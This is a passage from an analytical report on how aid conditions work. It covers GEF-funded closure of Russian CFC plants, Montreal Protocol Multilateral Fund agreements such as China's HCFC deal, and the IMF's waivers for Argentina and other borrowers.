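Production stopped by December 2000, and the enterprises had permanently shut down their production capacity by June 2001, according to the World Bank. The Bank formally verified the closures in July 2002. Its monitors returned in June 2003 and July 2004 and found all seven plants still closed.

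The cost per kilogram depends on which tonnage one divides by. These figures divide the full $26.2 million by four possible measures of what the donors bought:

| Basis | Tonnes a year | Cost per kilogram |
|---|---|---|
| Capacity | 140,000 | $0.19 |
| Output in 1995 (unweighted tonnes) | 40,050 | $0.65 |
| Output in 1998 (ODP tonnes) | 14,196 | $1.85 |
| Output in 2000 (ODP tonnes) | 28,975 | $0.90 |

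The deal looks cheapest when measured by capacity, but about four-fifths of that capacity stood idle even in 2000. Closing idle capacity still had some value, because its owners could otherwise have restarted it when prices rose. The GEF's evaluators later credited the fund with removing nearly 29,000 tonnes of "production capacity", but that is the Bank's figure for output.

On any of these measures, closing factories was cheaper than converting their customers, which cost the GEF $4.49 per kilogram of annual use. The two results cannot simply be added together, because both totals can include the same kilogram of CFC, such as one made by a Volgograd plant and put in spray cans by a Moscow firm.

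### Why output doubled before the factories closed

While donors were preparing to pay for closure, Russian production rose from 14,196 ODP tonnes in 1998 to 18,778 in 1999 and 28,975 in 2000. In 1999 and 2000 combined, the plants made about 19,400 tonnes more than they would have at the 1998 rate. Assuming they would otherwise have continued at that rate, the extra output cancelled out roughly the first 16 months of benefit from closing them.

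The compensation terms gave producers a possible motive to raise output. According to the World Bank's 1999 document, the Russian authorities proposed to divide the money based on each firm's capacity, current output and closure plan, so a firm that produced more could hope for a larger share. But the total was more or less fixed, which meant the seven producers could not all gain, and there is no direct evidence that any of them raised output for this reason.

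Stockpiling is a better explanation, at least for 1999. Refrigerator repairers would need CFCs for years after the ban, and several firms with GEF grants would not finish converting until 2001. The government gave producers a 1999 quota of 6,998 tonnes for domestic use and another 10,430 tonnes to store and sell after closure. The total, about 17,400 tonnes, was close to what the plants made that year. The rouble had also lost most of its value in 1998, which made imports expensive and revived demand for Russian goods, including refrigerators.

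The increase of another 10,000 tonnes in 2000 is harder to explain. That year was the last chance to build up stocks, and the Bank expected the remaining stocks to last until the end of 2005. It was also a firm's last chance to look like a bigger producer before the payout, but the Bank had published its appraisal of the scheme by March 2000, so most of that year's production probably came too late to affect the shares.

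Whatever its cause, the rise in output improved the project's reported results. The World Bank reported that the GEF project had phased out 17,645 ODP tonnes a year, above its target of 15,354. But the target covered only the chemicals that firms used, while the result also included 8,611 tonnes of production. The Bank calculated that figure by multiplying output in 2000 by the GEF's share of the Special Initiative's cost. With output at its 1998 level, the same calculation gives about 4,200 tonnes, and the project would have missed its target. Counting use alone, the project phased out about 9,000 tonnes. A fund can avoid this problem by measuring output in a year before anyone expected to be paid for stopping production.

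### How much of the decline would have happened anyway?

The GEF's evaluators tried to measure the effect of the aid in all 18 countries. They counted nearly $183 million in approved funding and $138 million in actual spending. Much of the gap arises because the approved sum includes donors' money for closing Russian factories, while the spending figure for Russia excludes the closures.

The evaluators wanted a control group of similar countries that had received no aid and, ideally, had never joined the Montreal Protocol. By 2008 almost every country had joined, and the few that had not, such as San Marino, were too different from Russia or Ukraine to serve as controls. The evaluators instead compared each country before and after its grant, and compared Russia, Ukraine, Kazakhstan and Uzbekistan with Brazil, Cameroon, Egypt and Romania, which received money from the Multilateral Fund. Since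 all eight countries received aid, the second comparison can suggest which fund worked faster or more cheaply, but not what would have happened without aid.

The data were also poor, because many countries had not reported their consumption every year. The evaluators filled gaps by averaging the figures for the years on either side. They acknowledged that their analysis left out chemical prices and the quality of government, which may have biased their estimate of the money's effect.

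The main finding in the aid's favour is that consumption of ozone-depleting chemicals kept falling when these countries' economies recovered. It had fallen in the early 1990s because they were poorer, so growth might have raised it again. The GEF Evaluation Office concluded that GEF grants had helped to break the link between growth and consumption. This is plausible, since a factory that has installed hydrocarbon equipment has little reason to go back to CFCs. But new laws and the end of Russian supply came in the same years, and a before-and-after comparison cannot separate their effects from those of the grants.

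The size of the earlier fall also limits how much of the decline can be attributed to the aid. The countries consumed about 304,000 ODP tonnes in 1986, 21,000 in 1996 and 1,665 in 2007. About 94 per cent of the decline therefore came before 1996, when most of the grants had not yet paid for anything. The evaluators estimated that the GEF had contributed to removing 19,260 tonnes of annual consumption, which is almost the whole of the later fall. Even if the GEF were responsible for all of that reduction, it would account for only about 6 per cent of the total decline from 1986 to 2007. The aid may also have prevented a rebound, but the size of that effect depends on how much consumption would have grown without it, which cannot be observed.

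Russia's use of ozone-depleting chemicals fell from about 40,700 tonnes in 1992–93 to about 7,200 in 1998, but the GEF's projects had removed only about 2,500 tonnes of annual use by May 1999. The World Bank itself attributed the fall mainly to industrial decline and the failure of weak firms. Twelve manufacturers made 3.5 million refrigerators in 1993. By 1996 the whole industry made fewer than 1.2 million, and the Bank eventually found only one household refrigerator maker it considered worth funding. Among aerosol makers, a large plant in Kazan converted on its own initiative and two others closed.

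Russian production also fell by 60 per cent in one year, from 44,865 tonnes in 1995 to 18,150 in 1996, before the GEF had finished converting any factories. The government's production quotas cannot explain the drop, because they allowed 35,000 tonnes of the two main CFCs in 1996 and the plants made fewer than 16,000. A plant at Chapayevsk made 2,029 tonnes of the solvent methyl chloroform in 1995 and none in the next three years, though it was not among the seven enterprises that later received compensation.

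Lost markets are a more likely cause. The January 1996 phase-out deadline closed most of the legal market in industrialised countries, and Russia began applying the export limits in Decision VII/18 that summer. Its recorded exports then fell from 3,954 tonnes in 1997 to 1,038 in 1998. The export limits probably contributed, but customers in Russia and the neighbouring republics were also buying less, and the available figures do not show how much each factor mattered.

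Nine of the 18 countries later joined the European Union. The evaluators found that these countries had the strongest controls, in some respects stricter than the Protocol required. None of them joined before 2004, when most of the factory conversions were complete, so membership better explains why the controls lasted than why the factories converted. But candidates had to adopt EU law before joining, and membership was a far larger reward than any GEF grant. In those countries, the aid may have paid for changes that governments already had a strong reason to make.

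### Was it the money or the threat of losing it?

The aid helped firms comply. Of 71 firms the evaluators visited or surveyed, 54 were still in business in 2009. The World Bank thought few of the major users it financed in Russia would have survived without the project. Both findings partly reflect how the Bank chose firms. For the third tranche, it screened 63 possible projects and proposed 13, rejecting many firms because they seemed likely to fail.

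Some grants were also generous. The GEF Evaluation Office found that the Bank had based funding for two aerosol firms on a capacity of 20 million cans a year, when they were making 4.3 million and 6 million. At one site the money also paid for new buildings and road paving. This was poor budgeting, but it gave firms something to lose, because they received more than the cost of complying, while the governments that had signed the treaty received much less.

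There is less evidence that the threat of losing money changed what governments did. The GEF's requirement that countries ratify the London Amendment to qualify for grants seems to have worked. Eleven of the 18 countries ratified it between 1996 and 1999, as the grants were becoming available. Several of them were also preparing to join the EU, so they had other reasons to ratify.

Once a country had qualified for funding, it had less reason to worry about penalties. The Protocol's parties adopted 38 decisions about 15 of these countries, many of which mentioned possible sanctions. Many countries then missed their deadlines. Russia stopped making CFCs and halons about six months after the date it had promised. The evaluators reported that the parties never applied sanctions to any of these countries, although Russia had called the 1995 export limits sanctions. Money could also go unspent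 for reasons other than punishment. In Slovakia, for instance, $840,000 went unspent because the firm due to receive it became insolvent.

Payment for verified results has the strongest evidence, which comes from the Special Initiative. The enterprises controlled whether their plants closed, inspectors could check seven known sites, and most of the compensation was due only after closure. Altaivitaminy, by contrast, received its equipment before making any changes and never completed them.

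Even here the effect of the money is uncertain, because the government banned production at the same time and had promised to enforce the ban. A determined enough government might have closed the plants without compensation. The payments probably reduced the producers' resistance. One producer told the evaluators that its compensation for giving up 6,124 tonnes of CFCs was appropriate, although its other operating costs had risen.

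### What lapsed when the money ended

The closed factories stayed closed, but much of the administration that the aid had paid for did not last. Russia abolished the project's management unit in 2004. By then, the country's interagency ozone commission, which had coordinated policy for most of the project, had stopped working. In 2009, the GEF Evaluation Office could not identify any ministry staff in Russia or Ukraine actively managing ozone policy. Russia no longer collected data systematically, and its customs officers generally lacked the training and equipment to detect ozone-depleting chemicals.

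Russia retained some interest in the treaty and ratified three later amendments to the Protocol in December 2005, after the project had closed. World Bank staff told the evaluators that $3 million remained unclaimed in the Special Initiative's account and that Russia could still have it if the ministry submitted well-planned proposals.

Kazakhstan had similar trouble. Its ozone office depended on foreign grants and outside contracts, and when the GEF approved more money for it in April 2007, UNEP took two and a half years to release the funds. The project had supplied 100 machines for identifying refrigerants but had trained only 61 of about 5,000 customs officers. During the financial crisis, the government suspended its permit requirement for firms working with ozone-depleting chemicals. Imports of methyl bromide resumed, despite a promise to end them by 2004. Several foam makers had signed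 letters promising to use only technology that did no harm to ozone, but after the project ended they switched to HCFCs, which do some harm.

The new EU members did better. They had permanent budgets for their ozone offices and kept updating their laws, partly because EU rules kept changing. Outside the EU, governments had relied on foreign money for routine work that had to continue after the last tranche.

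Weak customs control mattered because old equipment still needed CFCs. By 2009 Russian firms could easily buy CFCs locally, with labels suggesting they came from China. Investigators later uncovered secret production of CFC-11 there.

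## How do environmental funds write conditions into their payments?

The Montreal Protocol's parties first threatened to cut off a developing country's money over missing statistics. Every party had to report its baseline, the past production and consumption of ozone-depleting substances used to measure later cuts. Fifty-one developing countries were overdue with these figures by 1994. That year, prompted by donors' concerns, the parties adopted a rule that a country must report its baseline within a year or lose its funding. The year began once the Multilateral Fund had approved the country's national programme and paid to strengthen its ozone office.

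Mauritania still sent no figures. The treaty's Implementation Committee recommended withdrawing Mauritania's "Article 5" status, which is for developing countries with low consumption per person. Countries with that status can draw on the fund and have ten extra years to phase out the main CFCs and halons. According to Victor, Mauritania sent its figures within days, just before the Meeting of the Parties was due to adopt the decision.

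This was a very easy case. The Secretariat needed only its own files to see which countries had not sent their figures. Reporting required little of Mauritania, since the fund's grants typically covered the work, outside consultants often did it, and the Protocol allowed estimates. If Mauritania had refused, it would have lost all future grants and the ten-year grace period. The Committee also did not check whether countries' figures were correct.

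Some countries reported without any threat to their funding. In 1993, before the parties had adopted the penalty, the Committee invited nine countries to explain why their baselines were missing. Six came, and five countries brought the data or sent it shortly beforehand. Mauritania had been more stubborn, so the threat probably mattered there, but that is only one case.

Tying money to statistics also gives governments a reason to revisit them. In 1995 five developing countries exceeded the consumption threshold for Article 5 status. Kuwait said its halon figure contained a typographical error, and Lebanon disputed the population estimate behind its consumption per person. These corrections put both countries back below the threshold. Both may have been right, but the Committee had advised that a country's own population figure must prevail over the United Nations' figure, so a state close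 to the threshold could supply one of the numbers that decided whether it kept its money.

### Why the fund was slow to go further

The 1994 rule covered only baselines. Countries must also report figures every year, and in 1995 about half of all parties had not yet submitted theirs for 1993. Victor thought the parties could reasonably extend the penalty to annual reports if they allowed two or three years' grace, but he warned against using it widely. Many developing countries had joined the Protocol because its members restricted trade with outsiders and because the fund would pay the extra cost of complying. If they lost the money, a critical group of them might make and use the chemicals outside the treaty.

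Leaving would be risky for those countries too, since the trade restrictions would then apply to them. But the restrictions would hurt them less if several countries left together and one of them could supply the rest. Victor also called conditionality a blunt instrument. It is useful in extreme cases but hard to apply to a government that is trying in good faith and has run into unforeseen problems.

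The agencies that carry out the fund's projects, such as the World Bank, had little reason to press for penalties. Victor found that they were mainly concerned with spending the money and often took the recipient's side. By the end of 1995, neither the agencies nor the fund had ever brought a breach to the Implementation Committee.

### A contract with annual limits

Victor expected the argument to return once developing countries faced real limits on the chemicals themselves. The fund later wrote such limits into multi-year agreements, which state what a country must do before each payment and what it will lose if it fails.

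In the 2012 *Updated Agreement Between the Government of China and the Executive Committee*, the Multilateral Fund agreed in principle to pay China $270 million from 2011 to 2015, plus $19.8 million in fees to the agencies involved. China accepted annual limits on its consumption of HCFCs. The money was for industries that use the chemicals, such as makers of foam and air conditioners, and was separate from the grant China received in 2013 for cutting HCFC production.

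The fund's Executive Committee releases a tranche only if China has met its limit in every year for which figures are due. An independent verifier must normally have confirmed this, and the government must confirm that it has an enforceable system of licences and quotas. China must also have spent more than 20 per cent of the previous tranche for the relevant industry, made significant progress on the work, and submitted a plan for the next stage.

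When the money is for converting factories, China must supply a report on a random sample of the production lines converted that year. The sample must include at least 5 per cent of the lines and account for at least 10 per cent of the consumption that the industry eliminated. Most converted lines can therefore go unvisited. Inspectors who sample declared lines will also miss undeclared ones, the kind of gap that secret CFC-11 production in China later exposed.

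The World Bank verifies the national totals. It also leads the $73 million plan for rigid foam, for which it receives $5.3 million in fees. It is independent of the Chinese government but has a financial interest in the programme continuing.

### What a missed limit would cost

China's agreement set slightly tighter limits than the Protocol. For 2013, the Protocol allowed China 19,269 ODP tonnes and the agreement allowed 18,865. If China had used 19,065, it would have complied with the Protocol but exceeded the agreement's limit by 200 tonnes.

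China would first have lost its entitlement to the next tranche, worth $32.4 million in 2014. The Executive Committee could have reinstated the money on a new schedule once China had met its outstanding obligations. At an interest rate of 5 per cent, a year's delay would have cost China about $1.6 million.

The Committee could also have reduced the total funding by a set amount for each kilogram of reduction that China had failed to achieve. An appendix to the agreement sets the rate. The fund had promised $270 million to eliminate 3,386 ODP tonnes, an average of about $80 per ODP kilogram. A deduction of $80 per kilogram would therefore take back the price of the missing reduction, while any lower rate would let China keep part of the payment for cuts it had not made. For a shortfall of 200 tonnes, the $80 rate would deduct $16 million, which is half of the 2014 tranche and ten times the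 cost of the delay.

The $80 per ODP kilogram is equivalent to about $4.70 per kilogram of HCFC, because HCFCs destroy much less ozone per kilogram than CFC-11. *EIA Briefing to the 97th Meeting of the Executive Committee* (2025), from the Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, puts developing countries' latest annual HCFC consumption at 12,857 ODP tonnes, or 218,555 ordinary tonnes, which makes one ODP kilogram about 17 kilograms of HCFC.

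A factory may keep using HCFCs even when it saves less than its country loses, because the deduction comes out of national funding and not from the factory that caused the breach. The agreement therefore calls for licences and quotas, so that the government can protect its funding by imposing limits on firms.

Once the Committee has ruled on a breach, that breach no longer blocks later tranches. The deduction in effect puts a price on non-compliance and lets the relationship continue, so it is less likely to drive a country out of the treaty than the loss of status Mauritania faced. But a government can decide to accept the deduction rather than comply.

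### Most of the money came before the test

The agreement's timing weakened its conditions because the Executive Committee considers each year's tranche at its last meeting of that year, before the year's consumption figures exist.

| Year | Tranche | HCFC limit (ODP tonnes) | Limits the Committee could check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2011 | $127.0 million | None | None |
| 2012 | $32.9 million | None | None |
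| 2013 | $37.8 million | 18,865 | None |
| 2014 | $32.4 million | 18,865 | 2013 |
| 2015 | $39.9 million | 16,979 | 2013 and 2014 |

About $198 million, or 73 per cent of the money, was due before anyone could check compliance with any annual limit. The limits for 2013 and 2014 only froze consumption at the agreed starting point. The first cut, of 10 per cent, applied in 2015, and none of the five tranches depended on meeting it.

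Paying early made sense because a factory can't convert until it has bought new equipment. In the first years, the fund had to rely on its other conditions, such as progress reports and inspections of converted lines. But withholding later payments would have put little pressure on a country that took the early money, missed the 2015 target and needed nothing more from the fund.

After the first agreement, China still had 15,420 ODP tonnes of consumption for which it could seek funding, more than four times the amount it had just been paid to eliminate. The prospect of a second agreement probably gave it a stronger reason to meet the 2015 limit than anything in the first. As a phase-out nears its end, less future funding remains, so the fund has the least to withhold over the last few tonnes.

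### How often does the fund delay or deduct?

Late tranches, such as those UNEP reported in 2016, have been common enough for the Executive Committee to adopt a policy on them. Those tranches were late because work was slow. The requirement to spend 20 per cent of the previous tranche holds back money when this happens, even if the country has not exceeded any limit.

It is unclear how often the Committee has deducted money for excess consumption, though it may have had few occasions to. The Environmental Investigation Agency finds that developing countries as a group are ahead of the required HCFC cuts, which reached 67.5 per cent in 2025. They are also cutting HFCs, which replaced earlier refrigerants and are mostly harmless to ozone but warm the climate. The parties added HFCs to the treaty in the Kigali Amendment of 2016, and almost all have met their first HFC targets, according to the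 Ozone Secretariat's *The Kigali Amendment* (2026).

Even an exact count of deductions would be hard to interpret. As Victor argues about enforcement in general, a procedure that nobody uses may be useless, or may deter so well that nobody needs it. Good compliance could also result simply from the grants making the new equipment affordable.

The Environmental Investigation Agency reports that developing countries produced more HCFCs than they consumed in every year from 2014 to 2024, by a total of 19,976 ODP tonnes. Exports could explain some of this surplus, and the totals alone do not prove a breach. But an agreement that limits only consumption gives the fund no basis for withholding payment over surplus production.

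Reported emissions can also differ from what scientists observe in the atmosphere. In November 2026 the parties discussed a persistent gap of this kind for HFC-23, a powerful greenhouse gas. According to the Ozone Secretariat, they encouraged countries to voluntarily share emissions estimates based on atmospheric observations. They could not agree on arrangements for new monitoring stations, partly because of disputes over liability and data.

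### Conditions at the Global Environment Facility

The Global Environment Facility finances projects under several treaties, including those on climate change, biodiversity and mercury. Its rules mostly determine which countries may apply and how much they may receive. It does not normally sign a contract for national limits like China's.

A country generally has to ratify a treaty before it can receive GEF money for carrying it out, a rule that held up ozone aid to some former Soviet republics. The GEF went further with Russia by making its tranches depend on the Implementation Committee. Victor called that arrangement promising but doubted that it showed how the parties would treat developing countries, which were suspicious of such conditions and drew on a different fund.

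The GEF also pays no more than the incremental cost of a project, meaning the extra expense of producing a global benefit. If a government plans a $100 million power station and a cleaner design would cost $112 million, the GEF would consider a grant of up to $12 million. If the GEF refuses before construction starts, the government can build the cheaper station and is no worse off. If it stops paying when the cleaner station is half built, the government must find the missing money itself or abandon the work. A threat to withhold is strongest after the recipient has committed its own funds and before the donor has paid its share. Factory conversions often require the donor to pay for equipment in advance, which gives up much of that advantage.

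The Multilateral Fund follows the same principle. China's agreement would reduce its funding by the amount saved if it switched to a cheaper technology than it had planned. But paying incremental costs can be generous over time. Under the HFC funding rules covered in a 2025 Executive Committee report, published by the Ozone Secretariat, factories that had already switched to HFCs when they gave up CFCs or HCFCs could receive money to switch again. Some had made the first switch after the parties had agreed to limit HFCs. Paying twice makes sense if the aim is to end the use of the chemicals, and it still offers a reward to countries that might otherwise have nothing left to gain. It also gives firms reason to think that choosing a technology with a short future may not cost them much.

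In 2010 the Global Environment Facility (GEF) adopted a system that uses a formula to set aside a sum for each country's projects on biodiversity, climate change and land degradation. The formula takes account of the environmental benefits the country could produce, its income and its performance, which covers the quality of its policies and institutions and its record with earlier projects.

A score that reflects administrative capacity is a poor substitute for a compliance rule. A government with capable ministries can score well while missing a treaty target, and a poorer one with weak administration can score badly despite meeting it. The funding formula also works over years by changing how much a country may apply for, so a single breach does not stop a payment that is about to go out.

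### How treaty members instruct the GEF

A treaty's members can indirectly ask the GEF to change its rules by adopting guidance on policies, priorities and eligibility at their regular conference. The GEF's Council then turns the guidance into programmes, decides on spending and reports back to the conference. Members could in principle use this route to ask the GEF to stop funding countries that breach the treaty.

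Governments would first have to agree on the conditions, usually by consensus, and the countries at risk of losing money would take part in the decision. Even routine guidance can fail to win consensus. At the climate conference in Antalya in November 2026, governments could not agree on the Global Environment Facility's report or on new guidance to it, according to *'Antalya pact' at COP 31 collapses as EU brinkmanship derails decision* (Chatterjee and Kung, 2026).

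The Montreal Protocol is unusual in listing the suspension of financial rights among its responses to non-compliance. Under the 1992 climate and biodiversity conventions, by contrast, how far developing countries carry out their commitments depends on rich countries providing the promised finance. If a donor withheld money because a recipient had missed a commitment, the recipient could cite the treaty as an excuse for missing it.

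In 1996 Victor drew lessons from the ozone procedure for the climate convention, which was then designing its own. Climate negotiators later chose a much softer model. The Paris Agreement of 2015 has a compliance committee, but it must work in a "non-punitive" way. The Minamata Convention on mercury similarly describes its committee as facilitative. Neither committee can cut off GEF funds from a country that fails to comply.

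Lenders outside the treaties can also add conditions. Victor reported in 1996 that several multilateral institutions, notably the World Bank, required recipients to belong to all relevant environmental agreements and comply with them. In principle, this puts far more money at stake than any environmental fund holds. But to enforce the condition, a bank would have to delay a loan for a road or a hospital because of a breach in an unrelated field, and it has little reason to look for breaches when its business is lending.

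The ozone treaty's advantage comes partly from its parties' habit of reaching agreement, which has recently come under strain. In July 2026 two Eastern European countries were competing for a place on the Implementation Committee, the body that judges compliance. The Ozone Secretariat's record of a meeting that month includes a warning that the parties might have to vote for the first time in the Protocol's history.

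### The latest replenishments

Both funds depend on donors, who renew their contributions every few years. Donors have made $3.9 billion in initial pledges for the GEF's ninth funding cycle (Vietnam Investment Review, *Countries pledge $3.9 billion to Global Environment Facility*, April 2026). That money has to cover all the treaties the GEF serves, so the total is a poor guide to what any one country could lose for breaking one of them.

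The parties agreed in Kigali in November 2026 on $695 million for the Multilateral Fund from 2027 to 2029. According to the Ozone Secretariat, $360 million of this is new contributions and $335 million is carried over from earlier years. The previous three-year package, which IISD described as the largest ever, was just under $1 billion.

The new total is also well below the official estimate of need. The treaty's Technology and Economic Assessment Panel assessed the requirements in May in TEAP (2026). allAfrica's *Rwanda* (2026) reported that the panel's latest range by the Kigali meeting was $1.230 billion to $1.692 billion. The parties therefore agreed on 41 to 57 per cent of what their own experts thought necessary.

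The Ozone Secretariat calls the package adequate. Many delegates said it did not reflect countries' growing needs, according to EcoPortal's *Las Partes aprobaron una reposición de 695 millones de dólares* (2026). The $335 million carried over gives the Secretariat's view some support, because it suggests that slow projects may be limiting the phase-out more than the budget is. But some of that money may already be promised to delayed projects, which would make it unavailable for new ones.

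If money runs short, the fund's threats to withhold payments will weaken. When developing countries accepted a faster HCFC phase-out in 2007, the parties agreed that funding would be "stable and sufficient" to meet all agreed incremental costs. A country that misses its limit after receiving less than it needed can blame the donors, and the Executive Committee will find it harder to justify a deduction. Victor suggested in 1996 that if the fund proved inadequate, developing countries might make their compliance depend on getting more money.

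The sums at stake for most countries are small. By October 2026 the fund had approved first-stage HFC plans in 91 countries for a total of $174.5 million, an average of about $1.9 million each. Losing a tranche could cripple a small ozone office that pays its staff from the grant, but it might matter little to a finance minister.

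## What does the IMF's record show about cutting off loans?

Losing an IMF loan can leave a government unable to pay its creditors, whereas a finance minister may barely notice the loss of an ozone grant. The IMF has cut off many loans, but it has also excused many missed targets, including one that Argentina missed by $10 billion.

### How a programme works

A government that wants to borrow from the IMF sets out its economic plans in a letter of intent, and some of those plans become conditions of the loan. One kind of condition, called a prior action, is a step the government must take before the IMF's Executive Board approves the loan or completes a later review. For example, a government might have to pass a budget before it receives any money.

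Other conditions apply once the programme is running. Quantitative performance criteria are numerical limits on measures such as the budget deficit, foreign debt and the central bank's reserves. Structural benchmarks are reforms that are often hard to measure, such as restructuring banks or improving tax collection. The IMF also sets indicative targets, which are numbers it monitors less strictly, often because the outlook is uncertain.

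The Board reviews the programme periodically, usually after IMF staff have reached a provisional agreement with the government. If the government has met the performance criteria, the Board normally releases the next tranche. If it has missed one, the Board can grant a waiver and pay anyway, provided it believes the programme will still succeed, for example because the miss is small or temporary or because the government is already correcting it. A missed structural benchmark needs no waiver, and the Board considers it along with the rest of the review.

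If the Board does not complete the review, disbursements stop. They resume only if the two sides agree on a remedy before the programme ends.

Under the IMF's 2002 guidelines, a condition can require either an action, such as closing a state fund, or an outcome, such as holding a certain amount of foreign currency. A government can usually take the action if it wants to, but its currency holdings depend partly on how many citizens move their savings into dollars. Outcomes are closer to what the lender cares about, but when a borrower misses one, the lender has to work out whether the cause was bad policy or bad luck. The IMF says its performance criteria always concern variables that the authorities control, which is hard to reconcile with what happened in Argentina.

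### Argentina misses the same target twice

The IMF's Board approved a 48-month, $20 billion programme for Argentina on 11 April 2025 and paid $12 billion immediately. It planned a first review for June, with a further payment of about $2 billion (IMF 2025). One of the performance criteria set a floor for net international reserves, roughly the foreign currency a central bank holds minus what it owes. The measure excluded currency borrowed through swap lines (standing arrangements to exchange one currency for another) and changes in IMF credit, so Argentina could not reach the floor just by depositing the IMF's loan.

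Argentina missed its reserve floor in mid-June. The government asked for a waiver, a new payment schedule and modified criteria (IMF, *Argentina*, 2025). The IMF's Board completed the review on 31 July and released the money, a month or two later than planned. It also lowered the reserve target, according to LatinNews' *Economic Highlights* (2025). At 5 per cent interest, delaying $2 billion by a month costs about $8 million, although a late review can do more damage by alarming investors.

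| Date | Event | Payment |
|---|---|---|
| 11 April 2025 | Board approves the programme | $12 billion |
| Mid-June 2025 | Argentina misses the reserve target | None |
| 31 July 2025 | Board completes the first review | About $2 billion |
| End of December 2025 | Reserves are $10 billion below the floor | None |
| 21 May 2026 | Board completes the second review | About $1 billion |

The second miss was much harder to excuse as minor, since the shortfall equalled half of the original loan. The IMF's *Staff Report for the 2026 Article IV Consultation* (2026) attributes it to earlier delays in building reserves and to a rush into dollars before the October 2025 midterm elections, when the central bank and the Treasury sold foreign currency. Argentina met its budget targets but missed two structural benchmarks. Its budget lacked a medium-term fiscal framework, and it had closed only 29 of 31 special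 state funds because lawsuits had delayed the last two closures.

The case for a waiver rested on what the government did after the shortfall. Argentina's central bank began buying dollars every day and had bought about $7.5 billion by early May 2026. Net reserves rose by only $4.8 billion, because the country also had large foreign debts to pay. The government asked the IMF to modify the June 2026 reserve target to account for the earlier shortfall, and the Board completed the review.

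IMF staff wrote that Argentina had missed the reserve target "by a large margin" and called its performance through 2025 mixed. In the press release on the Board's decision, the IMF said implementation had "remained strong". Ten months earlier, after the first miss, the IMF (2025) had also praised Argentina's strong implementation. A finance ministry reading these announcements would reasonably conclude that it can miss an important target and still get paid if it keeps to its budget and changes its policies afterwards.

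By then Argentina had received $15.8 billion. This is slightly more than the payments in the table add up to, because the IMF counts its loans in its own unit, whose dollar value changes. Measured in that unit, Argentina had drawn 75 per cent of a four-year loan in just over thirteen months. The IMF had paid most of it on the first day, before Argentina could have missed a target. The Multilateral Fund similarly paid China most of its HCFC money before anyone could check the annual limits.

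It is unclear whether enforcement failed here. The IMF wanted the daily purchases, and the prospect of a $1 billion tranche may have encouraged them. But Argentina might have made them anyway, since the election was over, investors were calmer, and it needed dollars for its other creditors. It also had another source of dollars, because the United States Treasury had agreed to a $20 billion swap line in October 2025, while Argentina's reserves were running down. Argentina used only $2.5 billion of it and repaid that by the end of the year, but a borrower with such an offer has less reason to fear losing the IMF's next payment.

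Waivers are also common in programmes that seem to be going fairly well. The IMF's *Ecuador* (2026) includes a request for several, although the country's reserves were at a record high and its growth was better than expected. The IMF's *Papua New Guinea* (2026) includes a request for one at the sixth review, and credits the government with steady reform. A country with a dozen numerical targets will probably miss one eventually, and a lender that stopped paying each time would complete very few programmes.

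### How often does the IMF pay in full?

In *The IMF Approach to Economic Stabilization* (1999), the IMF economists Michael Mussa and Miguel Savastano examined payments under the arrangements that the IMF approved between 1973 and 1997. They found that the IMF paid out less than half of the agreed money in more than a third of these arrangements, and three-quarters or more in fewer than half. So the IMF does stop paying, and has done so on a far larger scale than any environmental fund.

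These figures are a poor guide to compliance, though. A government may stop drawing on a loan because its finances have recovered, and some governments arrange loans as insurance and never plan to borrow. A borrower can also miss its targets and still receive the full loan if the Board grants enough waivers. Argentina's programme, for example, reached the three-quarters mark in May 2026 after two misses.

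In 2002 IMF staff wrote that some of the IMF's guidance, including that on granting waivers, had "become interpreted so loosely as to have lost much of its force". A review three years later found fewer permanent interruptions, but temporary ones and delays to reviews had not declined. The IMF was waiving structural criteria at least as often as before, and more often in its ordinary lending to countries that do not qualify for cheap loans. But governments had become more likely to carry out the waived reforms eventually, so a waiver can amount to an extension of the deadline.

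The IMF later dealt with the problem by abolishing structural performance criteria, so a government that fails to pass a promised reform no longer needs a waiver. In 2018 the IMF's Independent Evaluation Office, which is part of the institution, reported that compliance with structural conditions had improved modestly over the previous decade. It remained concerned that borrowers did not regard the reforms as their own. Abolishing the criteria also changed what counted as a formal breach, so waiver rates from before and after are not comparable.

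Broader reviews look at whether programmes succeeded. The IMF's *2018 Review of Program Design and Conditionality* (2019) covers programmes under way between September 2011 and the end of 2017. There were 133 of them, according to The News International's *IMF aid programs mostly help but need fine-tuning*. IMF staff judged that three-quarters had achieved at least some success. The Bretton Woods Project's *The IMF’s 2025 Conditionality Review* (2025) reports criticism of that figure as vague, and the figure does combine full and partial success. It also measures whether a country's finances improved, which can happen when export prices rise even if the country hasn't complied with the loan conditions.

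The same review's findings on compliance were less positive. Governments carried out most structural reforms, but with growing delays. They completed fewer programmes, and more went off track, while the number of structural conditions rose. Staff found that completed programmes succeeded more often, though a programme is also easier to complete when the country's economy is recovering.

The IMF's newest review covers 132 programmes approved between 2018 and 2024, according to the staff presentation *2026 Review of Program Design and Conditionality* (2025). The Board concluded the review on 14 September 2026. According to Channel Africa's *IMF moves to make lending programmes more realistic, adaptable*, the IMF found that countries which acted early and persisted had rebuilt their financial buffers, while repeated shocks and failures of implementation had kept others from restoring their external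 finances. The sample period includes the pandemic, when many governments missed forecasts for reasons unrelated to reluctance to reform.

Among the resulting changes, the IMF plans to compare results regularly with a programme's original targets and to assess programmes more systematically when they end. The comparison may matter more than it sounds. If the IMF lowers a target after every miss, a government can meet the final version of each condition and still finish far short of what it first promised. Checking results against the original targets would reveal that shortfall.

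The IMF also intends to set fewer conditions. Bernhard Reinsberg, Thomas Stubbs and Alexander Kentikelenis had argued for this in *Unimplementable by Design?* (2022), a study of interrupted programmes. They found that programmes with more conditions were more likely to break down, and they blamed the design of the programmes as well as the borrowers. This pattern may be partly because the IMF is likely to ask more of governments whose economies are in worse shape. But each extra condition also gives a government another chance to fail and the Board another reason to start granting waivers.

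### Why lenders relent

The IMF's member governments have votes roughly in proportion to their financial contributions, so the largest economies have the most influence over whether to stop a loan, and they may want to protect a friendly government. The political scientist Randall Stone found in *The Political Economy of IMF Lending in Africa* (2004) that suspensions were shorter for countries with close ties to the United States, Britain or France. Since the harm from a suspension depends mostly on its length, a borrower with a powerful patron faces a smaller penalty even if the IMF suspends its loans just as often.

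Friendly countries may also differ in other ways, such as having better economic policies. *Politics and IMF Conditionality* (Dreher, Sturm and Vreeland, 2015) partly avoids this problem by studying temporary members of the United Nations Security Council. Ten countries hold these seats at a time, each for two years. The rotation has little to do with their economies, but their votes are valuable to the major powers while they serve. In a sample of up to 314 IMF arrangements with 101 countries between 1992 and 2008, Council members received about 30 per cent fewer conditions.

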